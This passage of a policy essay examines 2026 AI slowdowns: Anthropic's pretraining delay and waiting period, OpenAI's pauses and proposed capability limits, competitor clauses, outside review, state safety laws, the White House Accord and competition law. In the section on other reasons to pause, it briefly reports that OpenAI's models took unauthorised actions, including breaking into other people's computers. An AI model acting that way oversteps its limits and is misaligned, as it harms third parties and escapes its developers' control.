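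Amodei proposed three steps. In the first, each company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, to check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He warned that some of the most useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. In the third, democratic governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. The step Anthropic took alone makes a slowdown easier to verify, but only the other two would slow AI down, and they depend on other companies and governments.

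On 30 November Anthropic went further by itself. It put off pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, from November to January because it had decided that its next generation of models needed better security and alignment than it had at the time. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company would postpone the work further if necessary. Amodei said that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 staff to safety work, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

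Anthropic also began experimenting with a waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research to make later models more capable. Amodei presented this as a small first step towards a legal speed limit, which he suggested would require companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days.

Before Anthropic's delay began, OpenAI announced that it had resumed training. As far as the announcements show, the two companies never paused frontier training at the same time.

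### What a six-week delay postpones

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks Anthropic's six-week delay will hardly affect when AI becomes dangerous. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates a median postponement of dangerous capabilities of 2 to 3 days, or about 5–7% of the delay.

The number comes from the group's model of AI progress, which projects how a policy would change the dates when AI reaches milestones. The estimate assumes that Anthropic's other research and development continues during the delay, so the company can presumably keep improving its methods and start a better run in January than it would have in November. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. He calls the model's related estimates highly uncertain medians from wide ranges, and there is no reason to think this one is more certain.

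The waiting period looks more important than the pretraining delay in Lifland's model, because it applies again to each new AI model, whereas Anthropic has delayed pretraining once. If Anthropic kept to its 14-day wait throughout the coming period of rapid progress, Lifland projects a median delay of about two weeks to the full automation of AI research and about four weeks to the automation of nearly all white-collar work. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about 2 months and the second by about 3.5 to 5 months, on the generous assumption that it began in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement to a model.

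Lifland's figure of 2 to 3 days measures only how long the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. Anthropic said it wanted the six weeks mainly to protect its model files from theft and to improve alignment, so the delay could be worthwhile even if those capabilities arrived no later than they would have without it.

The estimate doesn't measure what Anthropic gives up, either. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month gap, while 2 to 3 days would be about 3%. Which figure is closer to the commercial cost depends on how much of the lost time Anthropic recovers by starting with better methods in January. The delay could be expensive for Anthropic and still do little to slow the development of dangerous AI.

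### Offers to slow down together

Staff called for a slower pace before their employers' leaders did. The "Pacing the Frontier" petition came out in July. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 1,134 staff at companies including OpenAI and Anthropic were among those who called for coordination that month. A petition can't commit a company to anything, but it showed executives that many of their employees would support restraint. By August, according to Axios, all the frontier companies had adopted the word "pacing", which Axios considered a blander term.

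In September, Altman told a meeting of all OpenAI staff that the company was open to slowing AI development alongside other leading labs, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). This was close to a conditional promise, but he named no standard for the other labs to meet and did not commit OpenAI to anything if they met it. About two weeks later, OpenAI briefly paused training without waiting for the other labs.

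That month OpenAI wrote that it would slow development when necessary, but that work inside individual labs would not be enough. It wanted shared standards, including standards for when development should slow or stop. Altman also asked the UN Security Council to support shared standards for frontier AI.

OpenAI made its most detailed proposal on 30 November, the day Anthropic announced its delay. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A lab would have to show it had enough safeguards before it passed each limit. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future to it, and called this a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make. They also wrote that it was imperative to keep building smarter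 AI, so their proposal would let development continue under these conditions.

OpenAI suggests measuring progress towards the limits with perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Lower scores are better, and a model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing evenly among 10 options. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed the measure a week earlier and published the company's own scores. A common measure would help with one weakness of competitor clauses by letting developers compare how advanced their models are, but it wouldn't show how well a rival protects its models.

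Altman and Brockman argued that without shared rules, careful labs would fall behind, and they cited the "real competitive cost" of OpenAI's September pause as evidence. Constantin points out that they did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that didn't comply. They also did not say what OpenAI would do if the other labs refused.

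The proposal would allow limits to loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, while a clause in OpenAI's own framework lets the company loosen its safeguards when a rival's are poor. If OpenAI believes limits should depend on how well people can control AI, it's hard to see why it needs the clause for anything except misuse.

### Other reasons to pause

A company might slow down for reasons that have little to do with keeping a promise or protecting the world. OpenAI's obvious reason was that its models kept doing things it had not authorised. A company whose systems are breaking into other people's computers faces angry victims, worried officials and possible legal claims, so it has good reason to stop and fix its security whatever its rivals are doing. Both of OpenAI's pauses fit this description. They show that a developer will stop after its own visible failures,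 but critics and defenders of escape clauses were asking about more than that.

Anthropic's delay is better evidence because Amodei says no incident caused it, though outsiders mostly have to take his word for this, and Anthropic had recently had incidents of its own. In the LessWrong discussion of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a commenter called Archimedes suggested that the company might simply have finished pretraining one set of models and moved its computers to the next stage of their training, which would make the delay part of a normal cycle. Another commenter replied that someone inside would probably expose so public a deception, and a third thought Anthropic would be foolish to waste trust on such a small gain. Both replies are reasonable, but they address only outright deception. Anthropic could have told the truth about the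 delay and still chosen a moment when it had little to lose by waiting.

OpenAI was also short of computing power in September. It temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because demand for Astra was so high, Siddiqui reported. Pausing training can free computers to serve customers, which would have made the second pause a smaller sacrifice than it looked. The shortage can't explain the first pause, which took place before Astra was available, and there is no direct evidence that it influenced the second.

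Anthropic announced its delay on 30 November, less than two weeks after its stock market debut, so the announcement could not have raised the initial share price. A company preparing to sell shares might want to look responsible, but it might equally want to avoid telling buyers that its next model would be late. The debut may explain the timing of the announcement, but it does not clearly explain the delay itself.

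Pressure from staff is a more convincing explanation. Siddiqui reported that Altman's remarks followed resignations and widely shared warnings from former researchers, and security disclosures. Amodei describes putting similar pressure on competitors. He asks recruits who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few such conversations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this in general but worries that candidates might cite a practice because they think it will help them get hired. If Amodei is right about the effect, companies have a commercial reason to hold back a little even when no rival has agreed to, because good researchers might otherwise leave.

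The federal government pressed companies both to slow down and to keep going. Condon reported that lawmakers wanted companies to slow down and build better protections, and OpenAI voluntarily told the White House about Astra's delay. But President Trump considered fears of AI overblown and told reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Control of Congress was about to change when Anthropic announced its delay, and Lotz noted growing calls in Congress for new restrictions. A company expecting such laws might restrain itself first to influence them. The White House Accord of late September also encouraged outside evaluation, but Anthropic had already committed to such evaluation by then.

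Anthropic's delay may have depended on a rival in practice, though not formally. RogerDearnaley, another commenter on the LessWrong post, observed that OpenAI had lost about the same amount of time to its safety problems that autumn. OpenAI's two pauses add up to as much as six weeks. He also suspected that Chinese companies were falling behind because American ones had made their models harder to copy. Both developments would have made waiting safer for Anthropic. If Anthropic took them into account, it behaved somewhat like a firm in an assurance game, which holds back once it is confident enough that the others won't run ahead.

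### How the predictions did

OpenAI stopped training its latest models for up to four weeks when Anthropic had announced no matching pause, and Anthropic delayed its next model after OpenAI had resumed. Critics who said no developer would make a serious sacrifice for safety unless its rivals did too now seem to have overstated their case. Yudkowsky's recollection that AI companies always backed out of demanding safety promises when the time came also needs another exception, because OpenAI had promised to hold back a model at Critical and did. The exception is modest, since Astra was on the market within five weeks.

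Anthropic's six-week delay to one stage of training, with other research continuing, probably falls short of the long, costly pause that would make Mowshowitz admit he was wrong. It could come closer if Anthropic extended the delay well beyond January, or if a rival used the time to take the lead. In his December essay, he wrote that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost, sometimes doesn't, and at other times faces circumstances that leave it little choice in ways that are not obvious. It is hard to tell which of these describes the delay.

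Some defenders' arguments also fit these events poorly. An Anthropic executive had said it made no sense for a company to hold back while competitors were "blazing ahead", but OpenAI and Anthropic both did. Karnofsky had expected a company that stopped alone to lose credibility and help its competitors. This did not obviously happen to OpenAI, which had more demand than it could serve a few weeks after its first pause. But he was thinking of a long pause on ambiguous evidence, and a real break-in at another company is much less ambiguous. Anthropic's delay is closer to the case he had in mind, but it is too recent to judge.

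Amodei has also weakened the argument that a careful company must stay in front. He added in a footnote that the "race to the top" works to some extent for companies that aren't leading. Mowshowitz takes this as an admission that Anthropic could influence others without racing so hard. The two men barely disagree about a six-week delay, because Anthropic would still be close to the front after it.

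The defenders' prediction that careful companies would exceed their written minimum held up better. None of the duties to delay in Anthropic's appendix appears to have required its six-week wait, and Amodei did not cite one. He also described a race with small leads, so Anthropic was not relying on a comfortable margin, though it may have been when it held back its Mythos-class models in the spring. This gives some support to Anthropic's statement that it would consider pausing even without a duty to. Critics can fairly point out that outsiders learn little from a voluntary delay about when to expect another.

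Much of what happened fits the views of both critics and defenders of escape clauses. Both would say the pauses were short because racing pressure allowed nothing longer. Critics could read Altman and Amodei's calls for coordination as making restraint depend on an agreement that might never come, while defenders could read them as an honest account of what one company can't do alone. The two executives' actions at least match their words, since they took small steps alone and asked others to join them before taking large ones.

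The competitor clauses went largely untested. Neither company publicly cited one as a reason to slow down, carry on or lower a safeguard. If one company paused alone for longer than its lead, that would test the two sides' claims much better, because a competitor could overtake it. Neither company has tried this. Amodei writes that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", but that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That condition depends on Anthropic's own beliefs, not on its rivals, which partly answers the complaint that a company like Anthropic can never decide to stop. It also means outsiders cannot know how close Anthropic is to that point.

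### Who sets the pace, and whether China must agree

Dave Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, objects to companies setting their own pace at all. The events of these months give his objection some force. OpenAI judged that it had a problem, then decided how much work to stop and when its safeguards were good enough to start again. Anthropic chose a higher standard for its next model and will decide whether it has met it. People outside the companies, including those whose systems the models might attack, had no say in these decisions. Even someone who thinks every decision was right could object that the next one might be wrong. Altman and Amodei partly agree with Karpf, since both want shared rules, but their companies continue to decide for themselves until such rules exist.

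The US Treasury Secretary has claimed that a pause is out of the question because China refuses one. This amounts to a competitor clause for a whole country, triggered by China's refusal alone. The claim is wrong about short pauses, because OpenAI and Anthropic held back three times without China's agreement. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up 12% to 23% of such a lead, even if Anthropic recovered none of the time.

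The claim is stronger for long pauses. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, so China would probably have to take part. Even so, he would pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

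China's position in September was also softer than a flat refusal. Condon reported that Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed to share information about AI dangers and coordinate efforts to keep the technology safe, which is far short of an agreement to pause. Still, a government that treats China's refusal as final before offering to hold back itself can't know whether China would have held back too.

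## Whether disclosure, outside judges and law can make the condition bind

When a developer relies on a competitor clause, someone has to decide whether its condition holds. At OpenAI and Anthropic, that decision falls mostly to people who work for the company that would benefit. If someone with no stake in the outcome could overrule them, critics would have less reason to distrust the clauses, and defenders would have a better case for calling them credible. Several procedures already give other people a role. Most let them see and criticise the company's decision, but few let them stop it.

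### Announcements and board approval

OpenAI's framework requires it to announce publicly any use of its loosening clause. The rival may then reply, since it knows what safeguards it has and would not want OpenAI to call them inadequate. The clause does not expressly require OpenAI to name the rival, but OpenAI could hardly show that its own safeguards were still better without doing so. However, OpenAI does not need anyone outside the company to agree before it goes ahead, so people who object can complain but cannot stop it.

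Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body the company created to help keep it to its public mission, can each block some decisions. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a risk report themselves and then inform both bodies. But if marginal-risk reasoning plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic requires both bodies to approve the report explicitly. The trust is probably the stronger check, because the board also has to think about shareholders.

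The rule applies to risk reports, which come out every three to six months, so it may come too late for a particular model. When Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis, but the policy does not explicitly require the board and trust to approve it. Anthropic can also start using a new model internally and explain the decision afterwards. The rule's phrase "a decision to move forward" could cover these cases, but Anthropic's executives interpret the policy.

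The matching clauses have no such approval rule, so neither the board nor the trust has to confirm what Anthropic's executives conclude about the company's lead or its competitors' safety arguments. This gap seems more serious than the timing, because those conclusions determine whether Anthropic must hold back.

Anthropic must publish a comparison with its competitors only if it rates the industry-wide risk as high. The approval rule does not include that condition, so Anthropic might need approval from the board and trust for an argument based on competitors even when it does not have to publish a full comparison. Anthropic can also remove trade secrets and other confidential material from what it publishes if it discloses each removal, and much of what it knows about rivals' unreleased models is probably confidential.

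### Outside reviewers and embedded evaluators

Anthropic's external reviewers can comment on a decision but can't block it. They receive the risk report within a week after the board and trust do, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. So the company could act on a report about five weeks before the reviewers publish any objections. Anthropic hopes to have reviews finished before the board and trust consider a report, and may require this later.

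The reviewers do have considerable independence. They and their organisations cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, the trust must approve their selection, and they can publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information. METR's finding that Anthropic had not adequately supported one of its low risk ratings shows that a reviewer will disagree in public. OpenAI promises less in its Frontier Governance Framework, writing only that it "may solicit" advice from outside experts.

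Amodei offered evaluators permanent, employee-like access but no veto. With that access, they could see more than a reviewer who mainly reads a report. A reviewer relying on Anthropic's description of its biological weapons filters would have had little chance of finding the gap that Anthropic missed for almost a year, but an evaluator with access to the systems might have found it.

A competitor clause depends on what rivals do, and evaluators inside Anthropic can check only Anthropic. Establishing whether Google's safeguards are convincing requires access to Google. If one organisation had evaluators inside every leading developer, it could tell each company whether the others met a standard without revealing their secrets. This could provide the "strong evidence" that Anthropic's matching clauses require, which a company can rarely collect about its rivals by itself.

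The most careless rival may also be the least willing to let evaluators in. If it refused, Anthropic would probably not have enough evidence to trigger its duty to match careful competitors. OpenAI would have to keep its safeguards, because under its clause a refusal alone wouldn't confirm that the rival's were poor. Embedded evaluators would therefore make both kinds of clause more reliable mainly among companies that cooperate.

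In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei also proposes that qualified third parties test the most powerful models for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The government could then block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks. He compares this to how the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, and wants protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

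The worry about favouritism is reasonable. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the Trump administration, argues that the administration's use of export controls against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every future frontier model, and that a programme is voluntary "in name only" if the government punishes companies that don't comply. A government that can stop a release for safety reasons may also be able to stop one to win a contract dispute, and secrecy makes it harder to tell which it is doing. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported in August that the White House did not plan to publish its framework for vetting models before release. If the framework is secret, outsiders can't use it to judge whether two companies have comparable safeguards.

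### Laws that make a developer follow its own framework

Three American states have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. *California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's SB 315 use nearly identical language. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) summarise the Illinois law for the law firm Skadden in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

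| Law | Duty to follow own framework | Independent audit | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Not required | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Not required | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Illinois, SB 315 | From January 2028 | Every year from January 2028 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

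In each state, the attorney general can sue a developer that breaks the law. Breaking a safety framework, which used to have no legal consequence, can therefore now lead to a lawsuit. But developers still write their own frameworks. The California law lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including capability thresholds and safeguards, and sets no minimum for any of them.

None of the three laws requires a developer to get an official's approval that a model is safe before releasing it. New York and Illinois come closest in form, because a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement. But the statement identifies the developer and its contacts, and does not cover safety.

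Under the Illinois audit, an outsider will judge whether a developer has complied. According to Levi and colleagues, the auditor must explain each deviation from the law, and the developer must publish a redacted report within 30 days of receiving it. An earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also barred financial ties between auditor and developer and banned payment that depended on the result. If a framework contained a competitor clause, the auditor would presumably have to check whether the developer had met the clause's conditions. But the auditor would have access only to that developer's materials, so it could more easily check how the developer reached its conclusion about a rival than whether the conclusion was true.

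### Whether the law would enforce the exception too

A developer that correctly uses a loosening clause in its framework is complying with the framework, so a legal duty to follow the framework would allow the loosening. If OpenAI put its clause into the document that California requires and a rival then made a careless release, OpenAI could confirm the facts, announce an adjustment and lower its safeguards. The attorney general would have no case under that duty. Without the clause, lowering the safeguards would violate the framework and therefore the law.

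This argument is correct, but the law would also enforce the clause's conditions. OpenAI could face a penalty if it loosened its safeguards without announcing it, or let them fall below the rival's. Anthropic's duty to delay while it has a clear lead would become legally binding if it were in the company's legal framework. A competitor clause with clear conditions could therefore bind a developer more firmly in a legal framework than in a voluntary one. A clause with vague conditions would mostly help the developer defend itself, since an attorney general would have to prove that safeguards were not "comparable" or that a rise in risk was "meaningful".

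Dishonest use of a clause would be riskier still. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it, wherever the developer makes them. If OpenAI knowingly misrepresented a rival's safeguards to justify loosening its own, it might break this rule even though the clause was in a voluntary document. But the ban does not cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that underrated a rival's safeguards by honest mistake would probably be safe.

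Officials would first need to learn of a violation. California forbids developers to retaliate against staff who work on serious safety risks for reporting one to the attorney general. If OpenAI used the clause without confirming a rival's release, such an employee could report it with some protection, provided the clause was in the legal framework. Employees are probably more likely to expose misuse of the clause than officials are to discover it themselves.

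A developer without an escape clause could still loosen its safeguards by amending its framework. California and New York require developers to publish any material change and a justification within 30 days, but no official has to accept the justification. A public amendment is easier to criticize than the use of an exception, but the safeguards would not necessarily be any stronger.

The penalties are also small. California's largest penalty for a single violation is less than one day's revenue for even the smallest company with this duty, which takes in about $1.4 million a day on annual revenue of $500 million. A court might find several violations, and a lawsuit could hurt a company's reputation, but the penalty alone is unlikely to outweigh the commercial value of releasing an important model early.

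The laws do limit marginal-risk reasoning in one way. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get in a similar form, but only if they can get it "from a source other than a foundation model" (a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model). A developer therefore can't argue that its model falls outside the definition because a rival's model already gives out the same dangerous information. New York's definition has the same exclusion. Anthropic took the same position in its 2023 policy, which left other companies' language models out of its baseline.

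This affects only whether a risk counts, since the laws leave the choice of safeguards to the developer. New York also expressly allows a developer to argue that someone else may be responsible for a harm, so a company could still blame its rivals after something went wrong.

### The clause is missing from OpenAI's legal framework

OpenAI has not included its clause on loosening safety commitments in response to competitors in its Frontier Governance Framework, which it identifies as the framework California requires under SB 53.

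The clause therefore gives OpenAI no obvious legal protection. If OpenAI loosened its safeguards under the Preparedness Framework and the remaining risk rose above the acceptable level, releasing the model would still breach the legal framework. The two documents largely cover the same dangers. For biological weapons, the legal framework's second and third tiers closely match the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical thresholds, so a model that triggered the voluntary clause would usually also be subject to the legal limit.

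However, OpenAI decides what level of risk is acceptable, and its legal framework gives no number for it. The framework also lists market analyses and insights from other deployed models among the sources for risk assessments, so competitors could influence the result, though no provision makes more risk acceptable because a rival is careless. OpenAI could also add a competitor clause later by publishing the change and a justification. It would have to present a material change to a board committee of the OpenAI Foundation and to the board of its Irish subsidiary for oversight.

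The separation also leaves OpenAI's strongest promise, to halt development at Critical, outside the legal document. The legal framework mainly covers models deployed externally and, in some cases, internal use. An attorney general could therefore find it harder to act against a broken promise to stop training than against an unsafe release.

Anthropic's position is less clear. It writes that its Responsible Scaling Policy "may serve some regulatory requirements", but that separate compliance frameworks address the specific requirements of laws such as SB 53. A company that keeps its matching clauses in a voluntary policy can describe how it would behave in a race without making those clauses clearly enforceable. The statute's "comply with" requirement may not cover every promise a company calls a safety commitment.

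The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for more explanation of why a risk is acceptable. OpenAI says that, under the code, it records this justification and the foreseeable conditions under which it might no longer hold, and updates its report on a model if it has reason to believe the justification has been materially undermined. Significantly loosening safeguards would probably require such an update. California requires public reports only for new or substantially modified models, so a developer that weakened a filter around an unchanged model might not have to publish one.

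The code is voluntary, but companies use it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The act also lets the European Commission demand that a company restrict or withdraw a model, so in Europe an outsider can block a company's decision. The code still allows some comparison with competitors, since it appears to let companies consider less secure open models when deciding how well to protect their own model files.

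### The White House Accord and a shared floor

A shared floor is a minimum level of safeguards that every developer must meet. The closest American attempt at common rules for the leading companies is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

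On 3 December, the companies agreed to deadlines. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that they must hire outside auditors by 31 December and meet January deadlines for control standards and board reviews. Deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has kept its promises. But Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as "nonbinding", and nothing announced so far gives an auditor power to stop a release.

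The accord mainly covers how companies supervise themselves, so it does not yet set minimum safeguards. Two companies could each have good internal controls, an auditor and an attentive board, and still choose very different protections against biological misuse. The auditors could eventually supply the evidence about rivals needed to apply competitor clauses, if they used a common standard and published enough of their findings.

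The accord might also gain some legal force indirectly. SB 53 requires developers to describe in a framework how they incorporate national standards and industry best practices. If a company wrote the accord's control standards into its California framework as firm promises, the state could penalise it for breaking them. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was also considering making the agreement binding.

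Even a binding floor would not remove every reason for a loosening clause. On the earlier scale from 0 to 100, a firm with safeguards at 80 could drop to 31 after a rival released a model with safeguards at 30. A legal minimum of 60 would stop the rival from going below 60, but the careful firm could still drop to 61, which is safer than 31 but well short of 80. A firm would have no use for the clause only if the floor were as high as the safeguards it thinks are needed and covered every developer whose model people could use instead.

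The accord does not have that coverage. Its six signatories do not include the Chinese developers, or Microsoft and Amazon, which both judge risk partly relative to competitors. The state laws also have gaps. A developer with less than $500 million in revenue does not have to follow a published framework, even if its model is dangerous enough to trigger a rival's clause. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York's law covers only models with some connection to the state, while California's may reach developers elsewhere.

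A legal minimum standard would strengthen a matching clause more than a loosening clause. Anthropic's duty to match careful competitors currently does not apply if some rival lacks a convincing safety argument. That would rarely happen if the law required every leading developer to make such an argument and independent auditors confirmed that they had, so the duty would be much more likely to apply. Anthropic could then commit to more without fearing that a rival would exploit its restraint.

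Lawmakers would still have to keep arguments about competitors out of the floor itself. *The Frontier Act*, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, defines protection as acceptable if it ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The definition refers to the model's own risk and does not mention rivals. But a company might count keeping a careful developer at the frontier as one of the benefits, which is close to the argument Anthropic already makes. A floor that set a fixed limit on risk would leave less room for this argument.

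Writing for OpenAI in September, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* and endorsed two California bills that would set rules for independent AI assessors and auditors. He also wrote that OpenAI would slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard, as its Preparedness Framework required, but he did not mention the framework's exception for a rival's conduct. If OpenAI wants rules that apply to everyone, it could support a minimum standard and limit its exception so that its own safeguards never fall below that standard.

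### Competition law

Companies can't simply agree among themselves to slow down, because American and European competition law restricts agreements between rivals that reduce competition. A joint promise to delay new models could look like an agreement to limit supply, and a safety motive may not be a sufficient defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

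Developing technical standards together, such as common tests for dangerous abilities, is much less legally risky for companies than agreeing on when each will release its next model. A competitor clause is probably also safer than an agreement on release dates, because each company can adopt its own policy without negotiating with anyone. But a very specific public offer, such as one to delay a named model until March if a named rival does the same, could look like an invitation to make an illegal deal.

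This gives companies a reason to keep their clauses general, although a clause would bind better if it named a standard, a date and a way of checking. Lehane wrote that OpenAI would work with other labs on voluntary standards "with or without government support". Without that support, the labs would have to be more careful about including any agreement on pace in those standards.

The government could reduce the problem by exempting agreements to delay from competition law or by requiring the delay itself. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reported that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, would co-lead the task force. His involvement could help companies learn what kinds of coordination the agency would tolerate, but it would not by itself make an agreement legal. A company that feared a lawsuit would still be safer obeying a law that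 made everyone slow down than agreeing with its rivals to do so.
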